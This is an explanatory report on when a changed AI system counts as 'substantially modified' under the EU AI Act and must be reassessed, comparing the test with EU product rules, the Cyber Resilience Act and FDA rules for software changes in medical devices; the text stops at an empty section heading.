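# Substantial modification: when a changed AI system must be approved again

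## Approval, baselines and the ways an AI system changes

In many industries a company may not sell a product until someone has checked it against legal requirements. Cars, heart valves and lifts all need this check, and some AI systems will too, once the main duties of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 begin to apply. But products keep changing after the check. A device maker patches its software, a carmaker sends new code to cars already on the road, or a developer retrains a model on newer data. Regulators and makers then have to work out whether the old approval still covers the changed product.

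Reapproval is a new assessment that the law requires before anyone may supply or use a changed product. Each body of law has its own test for when it requires reapproval. The AI Act's test is "substantial modification", which is, roughly, a change that the provider (the company that develops and supplies the system) did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

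### What an approval covers

An approval certifies a particular version of a product, for a stated purpose, on the evidence available at the time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool has passed an assessment for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to pick existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Even if the original tests were sound, they did not cover the new purpose, data or feature.

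The approved version, with its documents and test results, is the baseline against which regulators judge any later change. The baseline includes the intended purpose, which is the use for which the provider supplies the system, as stated in its documents and marketing. (The term in American device law is "intended use".) Providers have some control over how wide the baseline is. A vendor that has its hiring tool assessed for every kind of job has more to prove at first and less to reassess later. CERRE treats this as a strategic choice, since it settles in advance who will carry the burden of reassessment. Some regulators also let a maker submit a change plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass, so that the approval covers them from the start.

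### Three forms of approval

The AI Act borrows conformity assessment, a procedure the EU uses for many goods, from toys to lifts. The manufacturer shows that the product's design and production meet the legal requirements. For some products it does this alone, but for others a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, must take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules (2022) describes the mark as the manufacturer's own declaration, made on its sole responsibility even where a notified body took part. A CE mark with no number beside it can mean that no notified body took part, or that one examined only the design. The requirements apply to each individual item, so a toy that leaves the factory today must meet today's rules, even if the same model first went on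 sale under older ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes premarket approval as the most rigorous. It is for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life, and the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. For a 510(k) clearance, the maker of a low- to moderate-risk device shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as a predicate. De Novo classification is for a low- to moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a device that succeeds can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The lowest-risk devices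 generally need no review before sale. Substantial equivalence differs from the AI Act's "substantial modification", which compares a system with its own assessed state rather than with another product.

Vehicle type approval covers a type, which the European Union (2024) defines in the amended text of its vehicle regulation as a group of vehicles that share at least a listed set of features. A type can include variants and versions. The manufacturer applies to one authority in one member state with a folder of data, drawings and photographs. If the authority certifies the type, the manufacturer issues a certificate for each vehicle it builds, confirming that the vehicle matches the type. A car that departs from the approved particulars by more than the rules permit does not comply. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the original text, also requires the manufacturer to tell the authority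 without delay about any change in the recorded particulars. Of the three systems, this one has the most explicit baseline. An authority must also reject an application that presents an old type as a new one when the changes are too small to make it so, which stops a manufacturer from taking a refused car to one member state after another. Checks used to fall mainly on prototypes before approval. According to *EU Typgenehmigung*, a page by the German car industry association VDA, member states must now run regular spot checks on approved vehicles too.

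### When a changed product counts as new

The EU's idea that a changed product can become a new one is older than its AI rules. CERRE traces the AI Act's test to the *Blue Guide*, which the Commission first issued in 2000 and which is soft law, without binding force. Under the 2022 edition, a product that someone has significantly changed or overhauled after it went into service counts as new if three conditions all hold:

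1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
3. Someone makes the changed product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

Because all three conditions must hold, many changes do not make a product new. A product is not new if a repairer fits a spare part that performs better than the original only because technology has advanced, or if its performance has changed without creating a new hazard or increasing the risk. However, a modified product that a different company sells under its own name counts as new even if the three conditions are not met.

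Whoever changes a product must judge whether the change makes it a new product. If it does, they take on all the duties of a manufacturer, including a full conformity assessment, although the Commission does not require them to repeat tests on aspects they can show the change did not affect. Showing this is often easy for a mechanical product but much harder for a neural network, because one round of retraining can change almost any part of its behaviour.

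Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a law firm's note, pointed out that the 2022 edition of the Blue Guide added a section on software. Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance, which needs no new assessment, as long as they do not change the product in a way that may affect its compliance. An update makes the product new only if it meets a software version of the three conditions. An update that might affect compliance, but that the manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment, is therefore not clearly maintenance and does not make the product new either. The Commission's general answer is to judge case by case. The approach has since moved from guidance into binding law, and CERRE notes that the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a similar definition.

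These conditions suit machine tools better than machine learning. Retraining a model changes its performance almost by definition, so the result depends on whether the maker foresaw the change and whether the risk increased. Nobody can be confident about the risk without running the tests again.

### How an AI system changes after release

An AI system is more than its model. The model is the trained core, and around it sit instructions, tools, filters, settings and the people who supervise it. A developer, or a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work), can change any of these. With the hiring tool as the example, the main kinds of change are:

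- Bug fix: the vendor corrects code that misread dates on CVs.
- Retraining on new data: the HR department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data: the vendor trains the tool on nurses' CVs so that it can rank nurses.
- Replacement of the underlying model: the vendor swaps the language model inside the tool for a newer one.
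- New system prompt or tools: the vendor rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input, or lets it search the web for information on candidates.
- Changed safety filter or threshold: the HR department lowers the score that puts a candidate on the shortlist.
- Learning during use: the model adjusts itself each time a recruiter accepts or rejects its suggestion.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. Lowering the shortlist cut-off takes a few seconds in a settings menu and involves no change to code or training data, but CERRE notes that it may alter the system's risk profile. Routine retraining on data of the same kind can improve performance for one demographic group and worsen it for another. In *Update Opacity* (2026), the philosophers of AI Ferrario and Hatherley also list revised oversight roles, new instructions for users and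 upgraded software libraries among the changes that can matter for compliance.

A system can also behave differently when nobody has changed it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them on the ward afterwards, with tighter alarm settings for those rated high-risk. The vendor of the rating system recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. But the scores the ward system receives no longer mean what they did when it was validated, so it may get worse at spotting patients in trouble. Each product could pass a test of its own changes while the way they work together changes. The same can happen in any chain of software where one program's output is another's input.

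### Learning during use and periodic release

Discussions of "AI that keeps changing" often treat two different processes as one. In learning during use, the deployed model updates its own parameters (the numbers that training sets) from new data, so there is no finished version to test. Copies at different sites can also diverge, a problem Ferrario and Hatherley mention briefly, because one hospital treats different patients from another. An assessor can test the initial model and limit how far it may change, but must then rely on monitoring. The AI Act has a special provision for such systems.

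In periodic release, the developer trains a new version offline, tests it, fixes its parameters and releases it. The model then stays the same until the next version replaces it. Most foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, change this way. Developers may train a later version on conversations with users, but the model does not ordinarily retrain itself while it answers. A chat assistant that remembers a user's name has usually stored it in a note, without any change to the model's parameters.

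Each release is fixed and could be tested before anyone uses it, which in principle makes approval easier. The difficulty is mostly the pace of releases. A developer that ships every few weeks would need an assessment every few weeks, unless the rule exempts some releases.

In practice, the boundary between releases is less clear, because developers often send a random share of users to an updated model to compare it with the current one, and two versions can then be in service under one name. General-purpose systems such as foundation models typically have no initial conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, and CERRE concludes that a test based on comparison with an assessed baseline cannot be applied to them without changes.

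### The two errors

A reapproval rule can be too strict or too loose. If it is too strict, repairs are delayed while they wait for review. The FDA warns that more oversight than a device needs brings unnecessary cost and delay for patients, and pulls its own staff away from high-risk and novel products. The average 510(k) submission is over 1,000 pages long, and the agency's goal for a De Novo decision is 150 review days, not counting the time the maker takes to answer formal requests for more information. Those figures are for whole devices, and reviewing one change could take far less work, but even a fraction of that process would be a long wait for a fix to a model that is already giving dangerous advice.

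Makers can also respond to a strict rule by leaving the model alone. CERRE worries that a broad reading of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems for fear of another round of compliance work. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, and companies like these would gain from a narrow reading, so its view may deserve some discount, but the incentive is clear. Leaving a model unchanged also carries risk because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, a model loses its fit when the world around it changes. An unchanged diagnostic tool would keep a valid approval even as its patients became less like those it was tested on.

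If the rule is too loose, the approval ends up describing a product that no longer exists. This can happen through cumulative drift, in which changes each judged minor add up to a large departure from the baseline. Suppose a rule lets accuracy fall by up to one percentage point per update without reapproval. If assessors compare each version with the one before it, ten updates could take a system from 95% to 85% without triggering reapproval. Comparing each version with the approved one would trigger it at the second one-point drop. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, but concedes that this would add to the compliance burden.

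Loose rules also hurt the people who use the system. A doctor who has worked with a diagnostic tool for a year has learned when to trust it and when to double-check it, and an unannounced update can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for users' inability to tell why the same input now gives a different output. They think it can arise even from updates that stay well within the approval, so a good trigger for reapproval would not prevent it. Telling users about every change would not help much, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, with thresholds that the provider sets in advance and justifies case by case.

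## The EU AI Act: substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, as does the concept of substantial modification. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the hiring tool that CERRE uses as a test case is high-risk.

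Providers of high-risk systems must meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### The definition piece by piece

Article 3(23) defines substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, gives the current wording, which the amendments of 2026 left alone. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

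1. It comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

The rule applies only to changes made after a system has been placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU in the course of business, or put into service, meaning supplied for first use. A vendor can therefore rebuild its tool repeatedly before launch without triggering the rule. After launch, the timing is less clear when a vendor tries out a new version on a share of its live users. CERRE points out that this could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.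 Article 60 provides a separate legal route for such testing of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor that sends one in twenty real job applications through a new ranking model outside that route has arguably already put the modified system into use.

The condition about foresight makes the initial assessment, not the previous version, the point of comparison. This favours a strict approach to cumulative drift, because a provider must judge its tenth small update against what it assessed at the start, even if the ninth version was almost identical. The Act does not specify how often a provider must make this comparison.

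The last condition has two alternative tests, one for compliance and one for intended purpose. Intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use described in the provider's documents and marketing, so a provider can change its system's intended purpose by rewriting a brochure. It is less clear whether rewriting a brochure can by itself be a substantial modification, since Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and a brochure is not part of the system.

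Recital 128 has no such condition. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law; they guide its interpretation but create no duties.) According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a high-risk system counts as new whenever its intended purpose changes or a change occurs that "may affect" its compliance. Article 3(23) covers only changes by which compliance "is affected". The difference is large for machine learning, since almost any retraining may affect compliance. The recital's examples, a new operating system or a new software architecture, do not settle whether retraining counts, because neither involves the trained model.

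### What a new assessment involves

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider intends to sell the modified system to others or the current deployer continues to use it. The Blue Guide's test for other products, by contrast, depends on someone supplying the changed product or putting it into service.

The provider of the hiring tool carries out the assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which notified bodies have a role. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match the documents. It then signs a new declaration of conformity, applies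 the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

To reapprove a hiring tool, the vendor must run new tests, prepare new documents, and accept legal responsibility by signing again, but it does not have to wait for an official to review the file. This weakens the worry that a strict rule would leave urgent fixes waiting for official review, at least for this class of system. The vendor also decides whether its own change is substantial, and an authority may learn of that decision years later or never.

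If a notified body assesses a biometric system, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. No outside body reviews changes to systems for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking, where the Act relies on the provider's own controls. The provider's quality management system must include procedures for handling modifications, and the system's logs must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification.

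### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the provider to describe in that record, in detail, the pre-determined changes to the system and its performance, and the technical solutions that will keep it continuously compliant. For a hiring tool that adjusts itself each time a recruiter accepts or rejects a suggestion, a thorough record would list the parameters that can change, how far accuracy and the differences between demographic groups may shift, which tests run and how often, and what happens when a limit is reached, such as a return to the last tested version. The Act provides no template this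 detailed. Since the 2026 amendments, small and mid-sized companies may also provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up. If that form is short, the baseline for judging later changes to a small vendor's tool could lack detail.

CERRE interprets the exception as exempting learning from reapproval only if it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. Changes beyond those limits could create new risks.

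Most AI products do not learn during use, so it matters whether a vendor that releases a new version every quarter can also rely on a change plan. It seems that it can. Article 3(23) excludes from the definition of substantial modification any change that the provider foresaw or planned, and point 2(f) of Annex IV is not limited to learning systems either. CERRE takes this view of its hospital example, in which the vendor of a surgical risk score recalibrates its model offline under a plan declared in advance, and considers the update likely to fall outside the definition. One could argue against this reading that Article 43(4) covers only systems that continue to learn, and that lawmakers would not have needed this exception if a plan were enough for every system. The reading also leaves open how detailed a plan for periodic releases has to be.

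### When someone other than the vendor makes the change

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy. The third party can put its own name or trademark on the system, make a substantial modification to it, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

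In CERRE's main example, a retailer starts using its hiring tool for internal promotions, which is probably a substantial modification. If so, the retailer would need its own risk management system, technical documentation and conformity assessment, even though it thought it had bought a finished product and may never have seen the model's training data.

The new provider cannot do this without the original vendor's help. The vendor stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new one. In June 2026 CERRE complained that the extent of this duty was unclear. The European Union's amending regulation, adopted in July, partly clarifies it by requiring the vendor to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The amendments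 also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

A vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that customers may not change its system into a high-risk one. This option suits the maker of a general chat assistant but hardly helps the maker of a hiring tool, which is already high-risk and so cannot be changed into a high-risk system. Suppliers of components, including AI models, have a separate duty under Article 25(4) to agree in writing on the information and access that a high-risk provider needs. CERRE notes that this duty has no opt-out, so a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to cooperate if someone builds its system into a high-risk product. The Act also does not appear to oblige a modifier to tell the original vendor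 about the change, so a vendor may not know that it is no longer the provider of one of its own installations.

Repurposing can happen without any technical change. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general chat system and writes a prompt template that feeds it a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, although the underlying model is unchanged. The case is much less clear if HR staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. CERRE is also unsure how to treat an AI agent that performs a high-risk task while following a broader instruction, since Article 25 is written for cases where someone chose the new purpose.

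Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification, as datalawgy describes them, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. A chat vendor that advertises help with hiring would therefore be the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer who used the system as advertised would not be repurposing it.

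### Four smaller changes to the hiring tool

The retailer's full set of changes is an easy case because it alters the purpose, the data and the functions at once. CERRE therefore adds four variants with one change each. It does not decide any of the four, so most of the reasoning below is an attempt to apply the definition to them.

**More job roles.** The retailer starts using the tool for every vacancy it advertises, but still only for outside applicants and with no new data or functions. The tool is still used only for recruitment, a single use listed in Annex III, and CERRE finds the threshold ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. The answer probably depends on the vendor's documents. If they describe a recruitment tool for all kinds of jobs, the intended purpose has not changed. If they specify entry-level retail work, using the tool to rank accountants goes beyond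 the intended purpose.

Even then it may not be a substantial modification. The intended purpose is defined as the one the provider intends, so a deployer who uses an unchanged tool for the wrong vacancies has changed neither the tool nor its intended purpose. The Act has a separate term for use outside the intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which a provider must take into account in its risk management. The retailer would breach its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions, but it would not become a provider. However, the tool ranks people against a competency profile for shop work, so in practice someone would have to write new profiles for other jobs, and that looks like a change to the system.

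**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on recent applications. If the vendor described this retraining in its initial assessment, with tests for each demographic group, the change was planned and the rule does not apply. Otherwise, the retraining is substantial if compliance "is affected". The high-risk requirements include standards for training data, so one could argue that any new training set affects compliance. All unplanned retraining would then be substantial, which CERRE would not accept because it wants routine maintenance to stay outside the rule. The question matters more to the retailer than to the vendor, because a deployer becomes the system's provider if its retraining counts as a substantial modification.

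**Changed scoring weights.** HR staff use the vendor's settings screen to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the shortlist cut-off. The vendor therefore foresaw that customers would change the settings, but it may not have assessed the results of every possible setting.

Changing a cut-off score can make a selection tool fairer by one measure and less fair by another. In an invented example, the scores of two groups of applicants follow bell curves of equal width, and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. With the cut-off one standard deviation above the higher group's average, 15.9% of that group and 9.7% of the other reach the shortlist. If staff lower the cut-off by half a standard deviation, the shares become 30.9% and 21.2%. The lower-scoring group's chance of selection rises from 61% to 69% of the other group's, but the gap between them grows from 6.2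 to 9.7 percentage points. A careful vendor would test the whole range of settings before the initial assessment and prevent staff from choosing settings outside it, so that any setting they chose would be a foreseen one.

**A swapped underlying model.** The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy. Of the four changes, this one has the strongest case for being substantial, because the old test results describe a component that has been replaced. According to CERRE, the outcome depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. The new model may not have existed at the time, so the vendor could have anticipated a swap but not how the new model would behave. It could still have set acceptance criteria, meaning test results that any replacement must reach before release. A vendor that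 did this and kept to the criteria has a good argument that it planned the change, but one that only wrote "we may upgrade the model from time to time" has a poor one.

### Does an improvement affect compliance?

Most updates are meant to improve a system, so it matters whether Article 3(23) covers improvements. On one reading, an update affects compliance only if the system met the requirements before it and fails them after. This reading would make the rule of little use, because it would require a new assessment only for systems that were certain to fail it and that the provider could not lawfully supply anyway.

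A change must be able to affect compliance without breaching the requirements. CERRE suggests that compliance is affected when a change makes a system meet its requirements "to a different degree", which alters the associated risks. It proposes that regulators look for significant effects on performance or on properties such as bias, robustness and interpretability. It also calls the definition direction-neutral, which implies that a large enough improvement counts. It mentions that a substantial modification could even make a high-risk system no longer high-risk.

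EU product law supports the argument that changes which only lower risk do not need reapproval. Under the Blue Guide, a modification is substantial only if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, and recital 128 presents the AI Act's concept as in line with the established one. However, Article 3(23) does not include that condition, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate.

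The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because changes that improve an AI system in every respect are rare. A hiring model can become more accurate overall but less accurate for applicants over fifty. To argue that a system "only got better", a provider needs results for each relevant group and condition, and producing them involves much of the work of a new assessment. The "only got better" argument is much stronger for narrow fixes, such as correcting code that misreads dates.

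### Is drift within stated bounds foreseen?

Under Article 43(4), it is fairly clear that a learning system needs no reapproval if it stays within numerical limits the provider set in its initial assessment. The provider could weaken this rule by setting very wide limits, but it would then have to show at the outset that the system meets the high-risk requirements at both extremes. This restricts how wide the limits can be, because a tool that is acceptable at 92% accuracy may not be at 75%.

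Drift can also come from outside the system. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, for example, a ranking model that nobody has touched can become less accurate. This is not a "change to an AI system", so it cannot be a substantial modification, however bad the results. Chains of systems raise the same difficulty. In CERRE's hospital example, the ward monitor's warnings got worse although nobody had altered it. The Act deals with cases like these through the provider's continuing duties to collect and review experience from the system's use after release and to correct a system that no longer complies. Whether that works depends on how well providers monitor, and a provider may learn little about what its customers feed into the system.

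### The Cyber Resilience Act's version of the test

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in a similar way to Article 3(23). The Act is a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products and applies in full from 11 December 2027. CERRE compares the two definitions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, too, a substantial modification is a change after release that affects compliance with the essential requirements or modifies the purpose that the assessment covered. Unlike Article 3(23), the Cyber Resilience Act does not exclude changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

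The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act restores something like that exclusion. According to CERRE, the draft distinguishes routine software updates from substantial ones by whether they bring new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Manufacturers are to consider whether an update opens new routes for attack, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, and the draft gives examples of both kinds of update. The Commission has also announced practical guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

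The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer than the AI Act about improvements. Under its recitals, a security update that only reduces risk and does not change the intended purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it alters how the product performs. This makes sense for security, where manufacturers must patch quickly and should not be penalised for doing so. The rule transfers less easily to a hiring tool, because retraining a ranking model often helps one group of users at the expense of another, which closing a security hole rarely does. CERRE therefore finds the guidance more useful for its method than for its thresholds.

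Many AI products will fall under both laws, and an update may be a substantial modification under one but not the other. Retraining the hiring tool on last year's applications would probably leave its cybersecurity unchanged but might affect its accuracy for some groups, so it could be substantial under the AI Act alone. Letting the tool search the web for information on applicants may well be substantial under both, since web pages can carry hidden instructions that manipulate the model. Providers would then need to analyze the same update under each law, and CERRE would like the Commission to align the two concepts as far as possible.

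### Systems already on the market

The same concept also determines how long older systems stay outside the Act. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that reach the market before the relevant date, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date. Operators include deployers as well as providers, so the rule as worded also exempts an employer that uses an older system without such changes from the Act's duties for employers. The Act's prohibitions still apply, as do data protection and other laws.

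Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, if a provider has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a system before the cutoff date, other units of the same "type and model" are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. For example, a vendor that sells its hiring tool to a single retailer in November 2027 could still sell it to new customers in 2031 without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launched an identical product in January 2028 would need one. The terms "unit" and "type and model" come from physical goods and are hard to apply to an online service that every customer shares.

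A significant change to the design after the date ends the exemption, and the provider must then comply in full. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page, "significant change" is equivalent in substance to substantial modification. However, the recital refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", whereas Article 111(2) and the 2026 recital mention only design. A vendor that starts marketing an unaltered old tool for promotion decisions might therefore lose its exemption under the recital but keep it under the article. Article 3(23) also defines substantial modification by reference to a system's initial conformity assessment, which an exempt system has never had. One could argue that the provider therefore foresaw no changes, so every change affecting compliance counts. Alternatively, the provider's own records from before the deadline could stand in for the assessment,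 but this would reward vendors for writing broad plans for future changes that no law required them to test.

The postponement also enlarged the exempt group. The cut-off in the original *Article 111, EU AI Act* was 2 August 2026. Hiring, credit-scoring and exam-marking tools released in the sixteen months after that date are now exempt, and AI in regulated products gains two years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private systems have no final date. A company could therefore make a single sale just before the deadline, leave the design unchanged and stay exempt indefinitely.

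Insofar as lawmakers defend the exemption in the recitals, they argue that operators need legal certainty and time to adapt, and that users should not lose systems they depend on. The lack of standards is a good reason for a delay, but it does not explain an exemption with no end date, and the 2030 deadline for public authorities shows that an end date was possible. In practice, many exemptions may be short, because a hiring model trained on applications from 2027 will become outdated and its vendor will want to replace it. But replacing the model would end the exemption only if it counts as a significant change. A narrow reading of substantial modification, which CERRE recommends to encourage improvements, would let vendors keep updating exempt systems and so prolong the exemption.

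### The guidelines that have not appeared

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how the substantial modification rules work in practice. In a January 2026 notice, *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*, the European Commission promised guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a page on the Portuguese government's digital site, lists updates and modifications to existing systems among the planned topics.

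Progress on guidance has been slow. The draft guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026 and came out in May. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) says that they cover only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting obligations will follow. In June CERRE still described the modification guidelines as forthcoming. It asked for a list of the kinds of change that matter, examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and text that engineers could use as well as lawyers. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was consulting on a template for deployers' fundamental rights assessments, but mentioned no draft on modification. The Commission had apparently not published one by early December 2026. Providers of Annex III systems then had just under a year to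 write their first assessments, including any plans for later changes, before their duties begin.

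## United States medical devices: when a software change needs a new clearance

American regulators have worked on this problem for much longer than European ones have worked on AI. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the agency has been trying to define which changes need a new clearance almost since Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. The rule for devices with a 510(k) clearance, the usual route for low- to moderate-risk devices, is 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) when it is about to significantly change a device it already sells. Two kinds of change count:

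1. a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material or manufacturing process
2. a major change in the device's intended use.

The rule also covers most devices that came to market through De Novo classification, and the company may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it. The word "could" makes the test strict because a possible effect is enough, which puts it closer to recital 128 of the AI Act than to Article 3(23). The FDA also counts improvements, since a significant effect can be positive or negative. The AI Act leaves open whether improvements count.

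High-risk devices with premarket approval (PMA) fall under 21 CFR 814.39. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, the company must submit a supplement and get it approved before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The effect need not be significant, so smaller changes count. The FDA's *PMA Conditions of Approval* mentions exceptions, including a special supplement called "Changes Being Effected" for certain types of change. The Code of Federal Regulations' *PMA supplements* section makes the company mainly responsible for deciding whether a change needs a supplement.

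### The flowchart for software

"Significant" and "major" are vague words, and the FDA concedes that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted them differently. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is its attempt to make the answer more predictable for software. It is guidance, so it binds nobody, but FDA staff use it too. Its core is a flowchart, which a manufacturer follows for each type of change:

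1. Is the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or device? If yes, a new 510(k) is probably unnecessary.
2. Is the change solely to bring the device back to the specification of the most recently cleared version? If yes, a new 510(k) is probably unnecessary.
3. Does the change create a new risk, or modify an existing one, that could cause significant harm and that the cleared device does not already control effectively? If yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
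4. Does the change create or require a new or modified risk control, for a situation that could cause significant harm? If yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
5. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance specifications directly tied to the intended use? If yes, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, such as a patch for a newly found vulnerability or new encryption and passcodes for remote users, does not need a new clearance. The manufacturer must check for side effects, and if it finds any, it must go on to the other questions about whether the change needs a new clearance.

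The exit for restoring a specification covers only changes that make the software meet its existing specification. The FDA gives two versions of a bug in which a laboratory analyser mixes new records about its chemicals with old ones. In the first, a programmer made a coding error, so the fix makes the software do what its specification always required, and the exit applies. In the second, the specification was badly worded. The manufacturer has to rewrite it and add a separate database, so it cannot use this exit and has to consider the risks.

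"Significant harm" means an injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment, permanent impairment, or death. The manufacturer rates the harm as it would be without any safeguards. The manufacturer also can't rely much on a low chance of failure, because the FDA does not think traditional statistics can give the probability that software will fail. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer judges the risk by severity alone. In one FDA example, a brain-activity monitor gains an additional calculated measure. An error in that measure could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, so the change needs a new 510(k). Removing a measure that customers ignored does not create this risk.

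The FDA is strict about changes to risk controls, meaning a device's safeguards. In its example, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. If the manufacturer lets the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops, it needs a new 510(k), even if its own analysis found the wider limit safe. If it only improves how the software calculates movement and stays within the old limit, it does not need one on this ground. Replacing an infusion pump's single blockage alarm with two alarms that give more information also requires a new clearance, although the change would presumably make patients safer.

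The FDA uses two ways of speeding up a laboratory analyser to show when a change could affect clinical performance. Shortening the chemical reaction to process 20% more samples could change the test results, so it needs a new 510(k). Moving samples through the machine faster, to process 5% more, does not affect the results.

### Factors outside the flowchart

A manufacturer that gets through all the questions still has to check a list of common software changes. Some, such as replacing a company logo on every screen, are harmless even when they touch a lot of code. But a complete rewrite of a core algorithm, meaning one that directly contributes to the device's intended use, may need a new 510(k) even if its claimed performance and risks stay the same. The FDA also expects fewer unintended effects in software built from clearly separated modules, which puts neural networks at a disadvantage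 because they generally have no such boundaries.

A change intended to significantly improve clinical outcomes, reduce a known risk or respond to adverse events probably needs a new 510(k), whatever the flowchart's result. Correcting code that departs from its specification usually doesn't require a submission, but redesigning a device because patients were harmed usually does, even when the repair is urgent.

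A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if its initial assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if every later test goes well. If the assessment shows no such possibility, the manufacturer must confirm this with routine testing and go through the flowchart again if a result is unexpected.

### Which version is the baseline

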